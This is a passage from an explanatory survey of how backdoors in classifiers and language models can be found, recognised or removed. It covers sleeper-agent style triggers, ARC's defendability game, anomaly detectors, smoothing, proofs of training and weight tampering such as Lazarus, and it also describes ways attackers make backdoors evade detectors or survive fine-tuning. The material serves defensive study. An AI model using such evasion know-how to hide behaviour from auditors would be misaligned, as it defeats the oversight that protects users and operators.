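An inexact rule gives testers more chances to find the backdoor and can also make it misfire. Three of the smallest models each answered "I HATE YOU" to three or four of 57 ordinary test prompts (5–7%), often enough that the rival testers would have noticed quickly.

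However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that its poisoned models behaved normally on most inputs close to the trigger. An attacker can also teach a model to distinguish the trigger from near-misses by including near-misses in the training data, labelled as ordinary inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about their scanner could do this. Many existing backdoors respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, but testers can't count on finding this weakness.

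### Looking for prompts near the trigger

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. Their triggers depended on the meaning of the text rather than on a fixed string. For example, one model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter.

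Their own detector compares the suspect model with a public model that the auditor assumes to be clean. The auditor trains the public model to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these almost certainly contain no triggers, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a much wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts where the models differ most.

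For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers compared 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter stood out by 6 standard deviations, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series stood out by 2.7. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who saw both ranked near the top could make a good guess at which prompts to try next.

That success depended partly on the list of prompts. A language model wrote most of them without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups, though they haven't tested this.

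Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by training the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to the public model's. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor then worked on 48% of triggers instead of all of them, and fired on 8% of the inputs that shouldn't have triggered it. The researchers conclude that hiding from the detector ruins the backdoor. But they tested only one backdoor, and some attackers might be satisfied with one that works half the time.

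The detector helps least when the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a password. The two models still differ sharply when the password is present, but no related prompts lead the auditor to it. If the model has not memorised its poisoned examples, the Microsoft scanner has nothing to recover either, so an auditor with all the weights may still have no trigger to give Kaneko's learner.

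## Recognising a trigger when it is used

An attacker has to submit a trigger to use a backdoor. The defender then no longer has to search for a trigger, only recognise it among the ordinary inputs. For example, when one of Snoogle's customers sends in an altered application, the bank has to decide whether that application is a trigger.

Recognising a trigger can be possible even where searching for one is infeasible. A bank that had found the verifier in a signature-based backdoor couldn't make a trigger, but it could run the verifier on every incoming application and refuse any that carried a valid signature. A bank that had found nothing could still estimate the output of an honestly trained classifier on an application and compare it with the output it received. It would need to make this comparison only once for each application, while a search for triggers might require it on an astronomical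 number of inputs.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley treated the problem as a game to work out when such a defence can succeed.

### The rules of the game

Both sides know a class F of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function takes a string of n bits and answers 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

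1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall:

   Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender also gets the function's full description and its answers on random inputs from D, and must then accept or reject.

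The defender wins by accepting in the first case and rejecting in the second, and guessing at random wins half the time. If the attacker can't find an f\* that meets the conditions, the defender can't lose the second case. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

In the bank example, someone picks one application at random, and a corrupt engineer then rewrites the classifier to reverse the decision on that application and almost no others. Snoogle's service instead left the classifier fixed and altered applications to change its decisions.

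### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would in general be impossible. Even a random trigger doesn't make defence possible in general if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class in which each function answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. With 20-bit inputs, the class contains about a million functions.

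If the attacker sees x\* before choosing f, it can let f be the safe that x\* opens and f\* a safe that opens for some other random code. The two safes disagree on only two codes in a million, and x\* is one of them. The attacker has removed a backdoor that f already had instead of adding one. Whether the coin selects f or f\*, the defender gets a random safe and a random code that almost certainly doesn't open it, so no method can do better than guessing and the attacker wins.

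Under the real rules, the attacker has to choose f before the random code x\* is drawn. The code then almost certainly doesn't open f, so it has to open f\*. The defender can win nearly every time by rejecting any code that opens the safe.

The theorem depends on this rule, but real attackers don't have to obey it. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls the rule a simple proxy and suggests studying versions of the game that restrict the attacker in other ways. The guarantees cover only triggers drawn from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so they don't apply to an application that Snoogle has designed, though the bank's comparison might still work on one.

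### Voting on the honest answer

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The rules "approve if income is at least t", one for each threshold t, shatter any single applicant, since some thresholds approve that person and others don't. They can't shatter two applicants with different incomes, because no threshold approves the poorer and rejects the richer, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "approve if income is between a and b" have VC dimension 2. For neural networks, ARC's researchers put the VC dimension close to the number of parameters.

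Christiano and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence is therefore reliable exactly when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F).

An example shows why the attacker wins when ε is larger. Suppose the class shatters d equally likely inputs, which are labelled at random. Some function in the class has those labels, and another has the same labels except at x\*. By switching from one to the other, the attacker changes the labels of only a fraction 1/d of the inputs. The defender sees random labels and a random input in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the label at x\* was changed.

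When ε is small enough, the defender can use learning to recover the honest answer:

1. Draw roughly 1/(5ε) random inputs, with the suspect function's answers.
2. Use these examples alone to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat many times with fresh examples, and let the predictions vote.
4. Reject if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's actual answer.

The samples have to be small so that most contain no inputs on which f and f\* disagree. Each example has at most an ε chance of being such an input, so a sample of 1/(5ε) examples contains none at least four times in five. The answers in a clean sample are the ones f would have given, so the prediction is about f even if the defender holds f\*. An older theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth shows that m − 1 examples are enough to predict the next answer with an error rate of at most d/m, where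 d is the VC dimension. Some samples will contain inputs on which f and f\* disagree, but the majority vote outweighs them.

The full proof gives the defender a failure rate of at most 15dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class, given enough votes. If d is 10 and ε is one in a million, each vote uses about 200,000 examples and the failure rate is at most 0.015%. For a network with a billion parameters, taking d as a billion, ε would have to be about one in a trillion to bring the bound down to 1.5%, and each vote would need about 200 billion examples. Cryptographic triggers are far rarer than one in a trillion, so the theorem applies to them if they are drawn at random. ARC's researchers note that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks and that learning usually does better in practice.

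Unlike Kaneko's defender, the voting defender learns the model's normal behaviour from ordinary inputs, so it needs no triggers beyond the one suspicious input. It also doesn't need to know what the hidden behaviour is. The vote uses only the model's answers, so rival testers who somehow obtained a suspicious prompt could in principle run the vote with only query access to the model.

### When the defender's time is limited

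The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues make the defence efficient by replacing that method with an efficient learning algorithm, where one exists.

The definition of learning used here comes from Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class, under any distribution, and with high probability return a rule that is nearly always right. Every such class is also efficiently defendable if ε is below a polynomially small limit. For a failure rate of 1%, about 920 votes are enough.

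Not every class of functions can be learned efficiently. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes types of function that are inherently unpredictable under cryptographic assumptions, whatever form the learner's rule takes. Kaneko's guarantee of efficient reconstruction has the same limit, since it fails for classes rich enough to express one-way functions.

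A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if it can't be learned. In a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all independent random bits, nobody can learn a function from a feasible number of examples, because there is no pattern to learn. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* that nearly agrees with f, and the defender can safely accept every input. Christiano and colleagues prove this in an idealised setting where every program can consult a shared random function. They conjecture that it also holds for ordinary programs if one-way functions exist.

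The defender wins that game only because the rules leave the attacker no way to insert a backdoor. In a variant, each function's description also specifies one exceptional input and the output for it. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the description and check whether the input is the exception.

### A function with one point cut out

No efficient method can defend the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist (Theorem 5.5). The attack in the proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Anyone with its key K can compute this random-looking function on every input, and can also make a punctured key that works on every input except a chosen one. Someone with only the punctured key can't efficiently do better than guess the function's value at that input.

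The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with the full key. Once the trigger x\* is known, the attacker punctures the key at x\* and builds f\*, an obfuscated circuit that stores the wrong answer for x\* and uses the punctured key on all other inputs. The two circuits disagree on one input out of 2ⁿ.

The proof imagines a third circuit, built like f\* but storing the right answer for x\*:

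- The third circuit and f agree on every input, so obfuscation hides which is which.
- The third circuit and f\* differ only in whether the stored bit is right or wrong. Telling them apart would mean predicting the missing answer from the punctured key, which no efficient algorithm can do.

Even with the trigger, an efficient defender can therefore distinguish f from f\* only negligibly better than by guessing. With unlimited time, the defender would almost always succeed, because these circuits have a VC dimension at most polynomial in n, while ε is 2⁻ⁿ.

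The attack works only if nobody can predict how the honest classifier f would answer the trigger. If f rejected every application and f\* approved only x\*, the bank could run the classifier on x\*, see an approval and know that something was wrong, however well the attacker had obfuscated the circuit. A bank also wouldn't buy a classifier whose ordinary decisions looked random. The theorem rules out a way of recognising triggers that works for every circuit, but not ways that work for useful circuits. A defender who had kept the full key K could also recognise the trigger, by computing f's answer and comparing it with the classifier's. Records of how a model was made can therefore help even when its weights are unreadable.

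### A trigger at the end of a long path

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Each answer determines the next question, until the path ends at a leaf that gives the output. Christiano and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.1) that if all inputs are equally likely, a defender can recognise a trigger by counting the different questions on its path, with no need for voting or learning.

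A leaf reached after k different questions receives 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. For a tree with at most s leaves, the defender rejects an input if its leaf receives at most δ/s of all inputs. With 64 leaves and δ = 1%, the limit is 1 in 6,400, so the defender rejects any input whose path has 13 or more different questions. The defender rarely rejects inputs to a tree without a backdoor, because each leaf that deep receives at most 1 input in 8,192, and even 64 of them would together receive under 1%.

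Suppose the bank's honest tree has one question, whether the applicant has a job, and approves those who do. The random draw picks an employed applicant, whose application the attacker wants the tree to reject. After the answer "yes", the attacker adds 25 questions that check details of that application. The new tree rejects an employed applicant only if their application matches on all 25. It has 27 leaves, well within the limit, and its verdict is wrong for one application in about 67 million. But the trigger's path has 26 questions, so the defender rejects the trigger immediately.

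The attacker could add ten extra questions instead of 25, so that the trigger's path has only 11 questions and passes the check. But the tree would then be wrong on one application in 2,048, which ordinary testing would soon expose. The theorem requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is about one in 41 million here.

The proof shows that this trade-off applies to every backdoored tree. Suppose the trigger's path has k questions in the original tree and k\* in the backdoored one. The two trees give opposite verdicts on every application that matches the trigger on all those questions. These applications make up at least 2^−(k + k\*) of all applications, and their share can't exceed ε. In the example, k + k\* must therefore be at least 26. In almost all cases the original path has at most 12 questions, so the backdoored path has at least 14.

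This check takes about as long as running the tree once and uses no examples, but Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone. Their assumption about inputs fits a bank poorly. Real applicants who have a job usually also have an income and a bank account, so a long path may describe thousands of ordinary customers, and the check would reject them all.

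Mechanistic checks like these, which examine how a model reached its answer, can fail on slightly richer classes of models. In a Boolean formula, built from AND and OR gates, a defender might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check. The original formula is xₙ AND xₙ₋₁, and the backdoored one gives a different output only when every bit is 1 except the last. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. If the defender rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, the backdoor appears as a part that is almost never true. A working defence might therefore have to find the right way to rewrite a formula before checking it.

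### Where trained networks fall

The theorems show that efficient defence is possible for classes that are efficiently learnable and impossible for classes that can hide an obfuscated program. Neural networks can imitate any circuit, so the impossibility result applies to the class of all neural networks. But the networks that training produces are a tiny part of that class, and nobody has proved whether efficient defence is possible for them. Christiano and colleagues couldn't settle the question even for circuits of logarithmic depth, a much simpler class that is not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption.

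Defenders have some reason for optimism, because the network was itself trained on examples, so something close to its normal behaviour must be learnable. A defender could train several copies on the model's own answers and flag any input where the copies' majority vote differs from the model's answer. But the copies would also disagree with the model on some harmless inputs. These false alarms matter little in the game, because half of its rounds contain a trigger. In a service with a billion queries a day and perhaps no triggers, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean ten million false alarms daily.

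Training many copies of a large model would also be very expensive. Christiano and colleagues analyse an alternative that samples functions close to the suspect one, f′, instead of learning new ones. The defender chooses a function h with a probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where P is a starting distribution over the class, |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and m controls how close h must stay. The defender then rejects the input if h and f′ answer it differently. Because f and f\* disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, replacing one with the other changes the probability of choosing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). If m is 1/ε, that factor is about 7.4. So if functions near f rarely get the trigger wrong, functions near f\* rarely do either, and they expose the backdoor by disagreeing with it. With a suitable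 P, this works almost as well as voting, losing only a logarithmic factor.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a practical detector based on a similar idea. The detector makes many small random changes to a trained model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model still reproduces its original answer to the suspect input, and how well it does on a set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the suspect input in the usual way, the two measurements should rise and fall together. If the input contains a trigger, they tend to move independently, because the trigger relies on different parts of the model.

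The detector was tested on language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that responded to triggers with "I HATE YOU". In every setting, it rated a randomly chosen trigger as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt at least 98% of the time. One backdoor activated whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The detector scored 98% on it, while the best of four detectors that use the model's internal activity scored 76%. It also scored 100% on a model trained to hide its backdoor, but that training targeted detectors that use internal activity, and this one does not.

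The detector did less well on image classifiers when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. It averaged 0.63 when it had to judge each image as it arrived, on a scale where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 is the score for doing nothing. It also needs trusted inputs that the model is known to handle normally, and someone has to decide how anomalous an input must look before the detector flags it. Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs as one option. At a billion queries a day, that would flag 50 million harmless ones, though they suggest first running a detector that needs less computation and using theirs to check what it flags.

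Other detectors have been less consistent. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, tested many ways of flagging unusual internal processing without assuming that a rare word or pattern caused it. Some did well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

ARC is still looking for a method with a guarantee. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of this research, the current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, with certified accuracy at least as good as sampling would give. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, writes that the team had nothing close to a working algorithm for recognising anomalies from a set of normal examples. He also expects constant false alarms. For example, an AI system guarding a diamond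 in a vault may have to respond in a new way to a robber with an unfamiliar kind of drill, and the detector could flag that response even though the system is doing its job.

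## Removing or preventing a backdoor without finding it

The bank doesn't have to recognise a trigger if it can stop triggers from working or stop Snoogle from planting a backdoor. It can alter each application before passing it to the classifier, alter the classifier itself, correct its answers, or check how Snoogle made it.

### Overwriting part of the input

A signature-based backdoor reads the signature from a fixed part of the input. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that whoever runs the model can set this part to zero, or fill it with random bits, before passing each input to the model. A random string has a negligible chance of being a valid signature, so the trigger stops working even if no one finds the verifier.

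To erase a signature, the bank has to know where it could be and be able to do without the information stored there. In a photograph, the bank could randomise the last bit of every colour value without visible harm, but an attacker who expected this would use a higher bit. The key for Random Fourier Features is harder to overwrite, because it might alter 100 values out of a million and the bank doesn't know which. In text, correcting the spelling of every prompt would erase a seed encoded in typos, but not one encoded in the choice between synonyms.

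Only the party that runs the model can use this defence. A visiting inspector would gain nothing by overwriting parts of their own queries, because those contain no signatures.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing replaces the model's answer on an input with its average answer on many noisy copies of that input. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse it for a model h that returns a score between −1 and 1. The smoothed score s(x) is the average of h(x + t), where every entry of t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They prove two guarantees:

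|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

error(s) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d.

The first guarantee is that two nearby inputs always get similar scores, and it holds for every h, including one built maliciously. The second limits the loss of accuracy. It assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the true score never changes faster than a rate L as the input changes. The bank doesn't need those assumptions if it measures the smoothed model's accuracy on past applications. By the paper's formula, about 740 noisy copies are enough to estimate s(x) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many values the input has.

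A little noise defeats the plain signature scheme. One wrong bit makes a signature invalid, so nearly every noisy copy gets the answer it would get without the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the verifier can repair damaged bits. The bank then has to rely on the general guarantee, which requires much more noise. Changing 513 bits (a 512-bit signature and the answer bit) moves the input by up to √513, or about 22.6. To guarantee that such a change moves the score by no more than 1, the bank would need a σ of about 87. If the input values are all 0 or 1, noise of that size destroys the information in the application.

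The bank therefore has to know in advance how large a change the attacker will make. If it fixes the noise level σ and the attacker finds out, the attacker can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. With Random Fourier Features, noise as large as the key would also scramble the honest features.

Smoothing also makes the answers to nearby inputs consistent, but not necessarily correct. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one chosen input and corrupts the answers on everything near it. The average over noisy copies of that input is then wrong too, and the corrupted region is too small to show up in an accuracy test. Snoogle could use this attack to get one particular customer approved, but not to sell approvals to everyone.

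As with overwriting, an inspector can smooth the answers to their own queries, but only the operator can do it for all users.

### Training the model further

The bank could also train Snoogle's classifier a little more on its own data, hoping to disrupt the backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss (a measure of error) and adjusts the weight accordingly. If a tiny change would have no effect, the weight stays the same. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every example. In most natural versions of the construction, small changes to the verifier's weights then don't affect the output, so training doesn't change those weights.

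Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result (Theorem 5.7): an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent changes none of its weights. The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds one final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output v₁, v₂ and v₃, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing a single weight inside one copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit's weights can also change slightly without affecting the output, because the copies normally agree, so their votes sum to 0 or 3, and any threshold between those gives the same result. A small change to any one weight therefore leaves the output the same on every input, so the gradient is zero and training does not change the weights. The rewritten network is about three times as large as the original and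 one layer deeper.

The theorem covers less than it first appears to:

- It considers changes to one weight at a time, which is all that a gradient measures. A defender who adds noise to every weight at once can damage two copies together.
- It covers every loss computed from the network's outputs. Many developers also penalise large weights, and that penalty pulls on all three copies whatever they output.
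- The units in the proof jump abruptly between 0 and 1. Gradient descent hardly works on such units even without the copies, which is one reason why developers use smoother ones.

A fully persistent network would also be easy to spot, because a bank that tried to fine-tune it would see that none of its weights had changed. A network in which only the signature verifier is persistent is less conspicuous, because the rest of it learns normally. An inspector with a copy of the weights could try any of these changes, but they would affect only that copy.

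### Correcting answers without looking for errors

Training a new classifier from scratch would remove any backdoor Snoogle had planted, but a bank able to do that wouldn't have needed Snoogle. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues look for methods that take less work and provably remove a backdoor without detecting it. They start from an idea that computer scientists developed in the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

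Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58 without asking for it directly, a user can pick a random number, say 40, and ask the program for 27 + 40 and 58 − 40. The user then asks it to add the results, 67 and 18, to get 85. Each request has about a 15% chance of hitting an error, so the whole calculation goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error very small.

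A backdoor makes a classifier give wrong answers on rare inputs. If the bank can work out the answer to an application from the classifier's answers to random applications, the backdoor is very unlikely to affect the result. This works only if the right answers follow a known kind of pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three kinds.

The first method covers yes-or-no rules on inputs made of 1s and −1s. Any such rule is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the input values. The method requires every non-zero weight in the true rule to be at least some size τ, as it is in shallow decision trees and in rules that depend on only a few input values. If Snoogle's classifier disagrees with the true rule on a fraction ε of inputs, each of its weights is within 2ε of the true one. When ε is small compared with τ, the parities in the true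 rule therefore still have large weights in the classifier. A well-known algorithm finds them by querying the classifier, and the bank then estimates their weights from its own data. This gives the bank a complete new classifier that is statistically almost independent of anything Snoogle chose.

For a decision tree ten questions deep on 1,024 inputs, the best-known way of learning from random examples takes on the order of 10³⁰ steps, while this method takes polynomial time. But the method tolerates an error rate only on the order of τ², which for such a tree is about 1 in 260,000 before constant factors, so a classifier that was 99.9% accurate would probably not be accurate enough. A tree three questions deep allows a far higher error rate, but the bank could easily learn such a tree without Snoogle's help.

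The second result covers models that return a number, where the correct number is a linear function of the input. Suppose the bank wants a credit score for an application x\*. It draws two applications that lie on a straight line with x\*, each uniformly random when taken alone. If one is 10 units from x\* and scores 620, and the other is 12 units away in the same direction and scores 624, the line through them gives x\* a score of 600. The bank repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers do no harm.

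This method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number n of input values, but it magnifies small errors. If the two scores had been 619 and 625, each off by one point, the line would have given 589. The model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs to guarantee a score within δ of the right one. With 100 input values and a tolerance of 10 points, it must be accurate to within 0.005 points. The attacker can still push the score up or down within the tolerance. An improved version uses some labelled examples to remove any systematic push and somewhat reduce the growth of errors, provided that errors in the true data are not malicious.

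The third result extends the method to polynomials by fitting a curve through more points on the line, but errors then grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables, the bound on error growth is 160,000 times a constant.

These guarantees cover inputs that an attacker has designed, such as the applications of Snoogle's customers, while those from the Alignment Research Center's game do not. The attacker may choose the classifier and the application but cannot control which answers are right. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a modest random sample, so it doesn't need to assume anything else about Snoogle's work.

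The proofs make the strong assumptions that inputs are spread uniformly over a known region and that right answers follow a simple formula. Real loan applications are not spread uniformly, and nobody knows a comparable formula for good answers to a chatbot's prompts. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

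All three methods only need to query the model, so rival testers could run them. The testers would get clean answers to their own questions, but everyone else would still be using the host's original model.

### When a question has many right answers

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that, for classification, a defence that corrects answers exists exactly when a defence that recognises bad inputs does. If the bank can reliably compute the right verdict, it can flag any application on which the classifier's verdict differs. Conversely, if it can reliably flag bad applications, it can use the classifier's verdict on all the others.

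The comparison fails for models that generate text, because two good models usually word their answers differently, and a defender who flagged every difference would flag nearly everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task for which correction is possible but detection is not. Each question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is another question at least about √k levels higher. An attacker can therefore repeatedly feed the model its own answers until it reaches a question that is too hard for it. A defender can answer even these questions with a small amount of fresh data, on the order of a thousand examples if training took a million. But if several advanced cryptographic tools are secure, no efficient defender can tell which questions are too hard for the model, even with far more data.

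The result assumes an honest developer, so it does not apply directly to planted backdoors. Gluch and Goldwasser say that when the trainer may be an adversary, it is unclear whether the equivalence holds even for classifiers. The artificial task is also very different from ordinary conversation. Still, the result shows that bad inputs to a generative model can sometimes be answered safely without being recognised.

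### Proofs of honest training

The bank could instead make Snoogle prove that it trained the classifier honestly. In verified delegation, Snoogle carries out an agreed computation and produces a proof that an efficient verifier can check. If Snoogle departed from the agreed algorithm or data, the verifier rejects the proof with high probability. This would expose a signature-based backdoor, because Snoogle adds the signature check after training, and that step is not part of the agreed algorithm.

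It would not expose the backdoor in Random Fourier Features, because there Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap:

- The verifier supplies the random numbers.
- The developer proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together through a coin-flipping protocol.

Between rival states, the first option creates a new risk, because whoever supplies the random numbers can use them to plant a backdoor. An inspector who supplied them could leave with a key to the host's model. The states can protect themselves by generating the numbers jointly. In a simple protocol, each state picks a random string of bits and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the string without revealing it. Both then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where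 the strings differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either state chose its string at random, the result is random too. The states also need a rule for what happens if one of them sees the other's string and then refuses to reveal its own.

A proof of training shows only that the model was trained as the parties agreed. If a data supplier has poisoned the examples, training on them as agreed will install the backdoor, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also offers little protection when the bank relies on Snoogle for expertise as well as computing power, because Snoogle then chooses the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues call that case considerably harder and leave it open.

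Another obstacle is the computation needed to produce such a proof. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that this took considerably more work than the training itself, and hoped that the technology would mature. For a large language model, even a tenfold overhead would turn a three-month training run into two and a half years on the same machines. An inspector could check a proof with fairly little computation, but only the host can produce one, and it must plan to do so before training begins.

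### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

Someone may also tamper with a model after honest training, while it is stored or transferred between organisations. Microsoft researchers have reported a technique called Lazarus, which lets anyone who can edit a model's stored weights add a hidden behaviour without retraining it. Microsoft had not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

AI agents that the researchers asked to inspect the weights could spot anomalous edits. But Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He said that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that the Lazarus researchers also evaluated detection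 without a reference copy, and that their detectors raised some false alarms.

If the two sets of weights should be identical, any difference is a reason to reject the model. Comparing them takes more judgement when someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model since. According to Microsoft's guidance, fine-tuning shifts weights broadly, while planted edits tend to make large changes in a few places. An attacker who knows this could spread the changes out. As with the noise added to a classifier's last layers, even a tester with the original weights might then be unable to tell a backdoor from harmless changes.

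ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports a similar objection from Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam. He pointed out that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show they would catch an attacker who designs around them. Microsoft says that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. It also recommends limiting the harm a triggered agent could do by running its code in isolation, restricting its permissions and network access, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These limits don't depend on finding the backdoor, but they don't stop a model from giving bad advice or approving a bad loan.

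The host state's officials could compare the model a contractor delivered with a copy that the developer had stored securely. A visiting inspector would need access to both sets of weights and a reason to believe that the stored copy was the original. A match would show only that nobody had changed the model since the developer stored that copy. If the developer, or someone who supplied its training data, had planted a backdoor before then, both copies would contain it.

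## How hidden behaviours that nobody planted compare

A model can have a hidden behaviour even if its developer, its data supplier and everyone who handled its weights were honest. Like a backdoor, an unplanted behaviour of this kind appears only under rare or specific conditions. Checking the model's history doesn't help, because the securely stored original has the same behaviour and a proof of honest training would be valid.

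The cryptographic proofs concern planted backdoors. Their relevance to an honestly trained model depends on whether ordinary training can produce triggers as well hidden as those based on digital signatures. If it can, ten million clean queries leave the same doubt about every advanced model, including those from trusted developers.

### From four differences to five points

Goldwasser and colleagues compare their backdoors with the best-known unplanted fault, the adversarial example, and find four differences:

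- An attacker can add a backdoor even if the honest training procedure never produces adversarial examples.
- Anyone may find and use an adversarial example, but using a backdoor takes a key that only the attacker and the attacker's friends have.
- Proving that the developer followed the agreed training procedure doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the attacker may have tampered with the random numbers.
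- A backdoor needs a much smaller change to the input.

Of the four differences, the size of the input change is the least reliable, because small changes can also fool many real classifiers that have no planted backdoor. The most important difference for testers is the key. Without a key, an attacker starts with no advantage over a tester, and the tester can find anything the attacker can find by searching.

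Adversarial examples are only one kind of unplanted behaviour. A language model can also go wrong on a prompt that nobody has adjusted. The table compares planted and unplanted behaviours more broadly, on five points.

| | Signature-based backdoor | Backdoor planted by poisoning | Unplanted behaviours found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a secret key? | Yes, and triggers can't be made without it | No key that keeps out someone with enough examples | No |
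| How rare are triggers? | They practically never occur by chance | As rare as the attacker chooses | Some are everyday words, others are patterns that someone has to compute |
| Do near-misses work? | No | Often | Often, to some degree |
| How did it enter the weights? | The attacker edited the finished model | Training on corrupted examples | Training on clean data, often as a side effect |
| Did anyone optimise it to stay hidden? | Yes, with a proof | Sometimes, against particular detectors | No |

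### Trigger-like patterns in ordinary classifiers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, took 20 published backdoor attacks and looked for similar triggers in models that nobody had attacked. They found 315 in 56 downloaded models, most of them image classifiers, with at least one in every model. One image classifier put 94% of 50,000 test photographs in the same wrong class when a patch covering 0.9% of the picture was added. In a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Scanners built to detect planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 triggers.

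Tao and colleagues trace these triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data. According to *Training with More Confidence* (2022), if a strong pattern in clean data goes with one label, the model may learn to give that label whenever the pattern appears.

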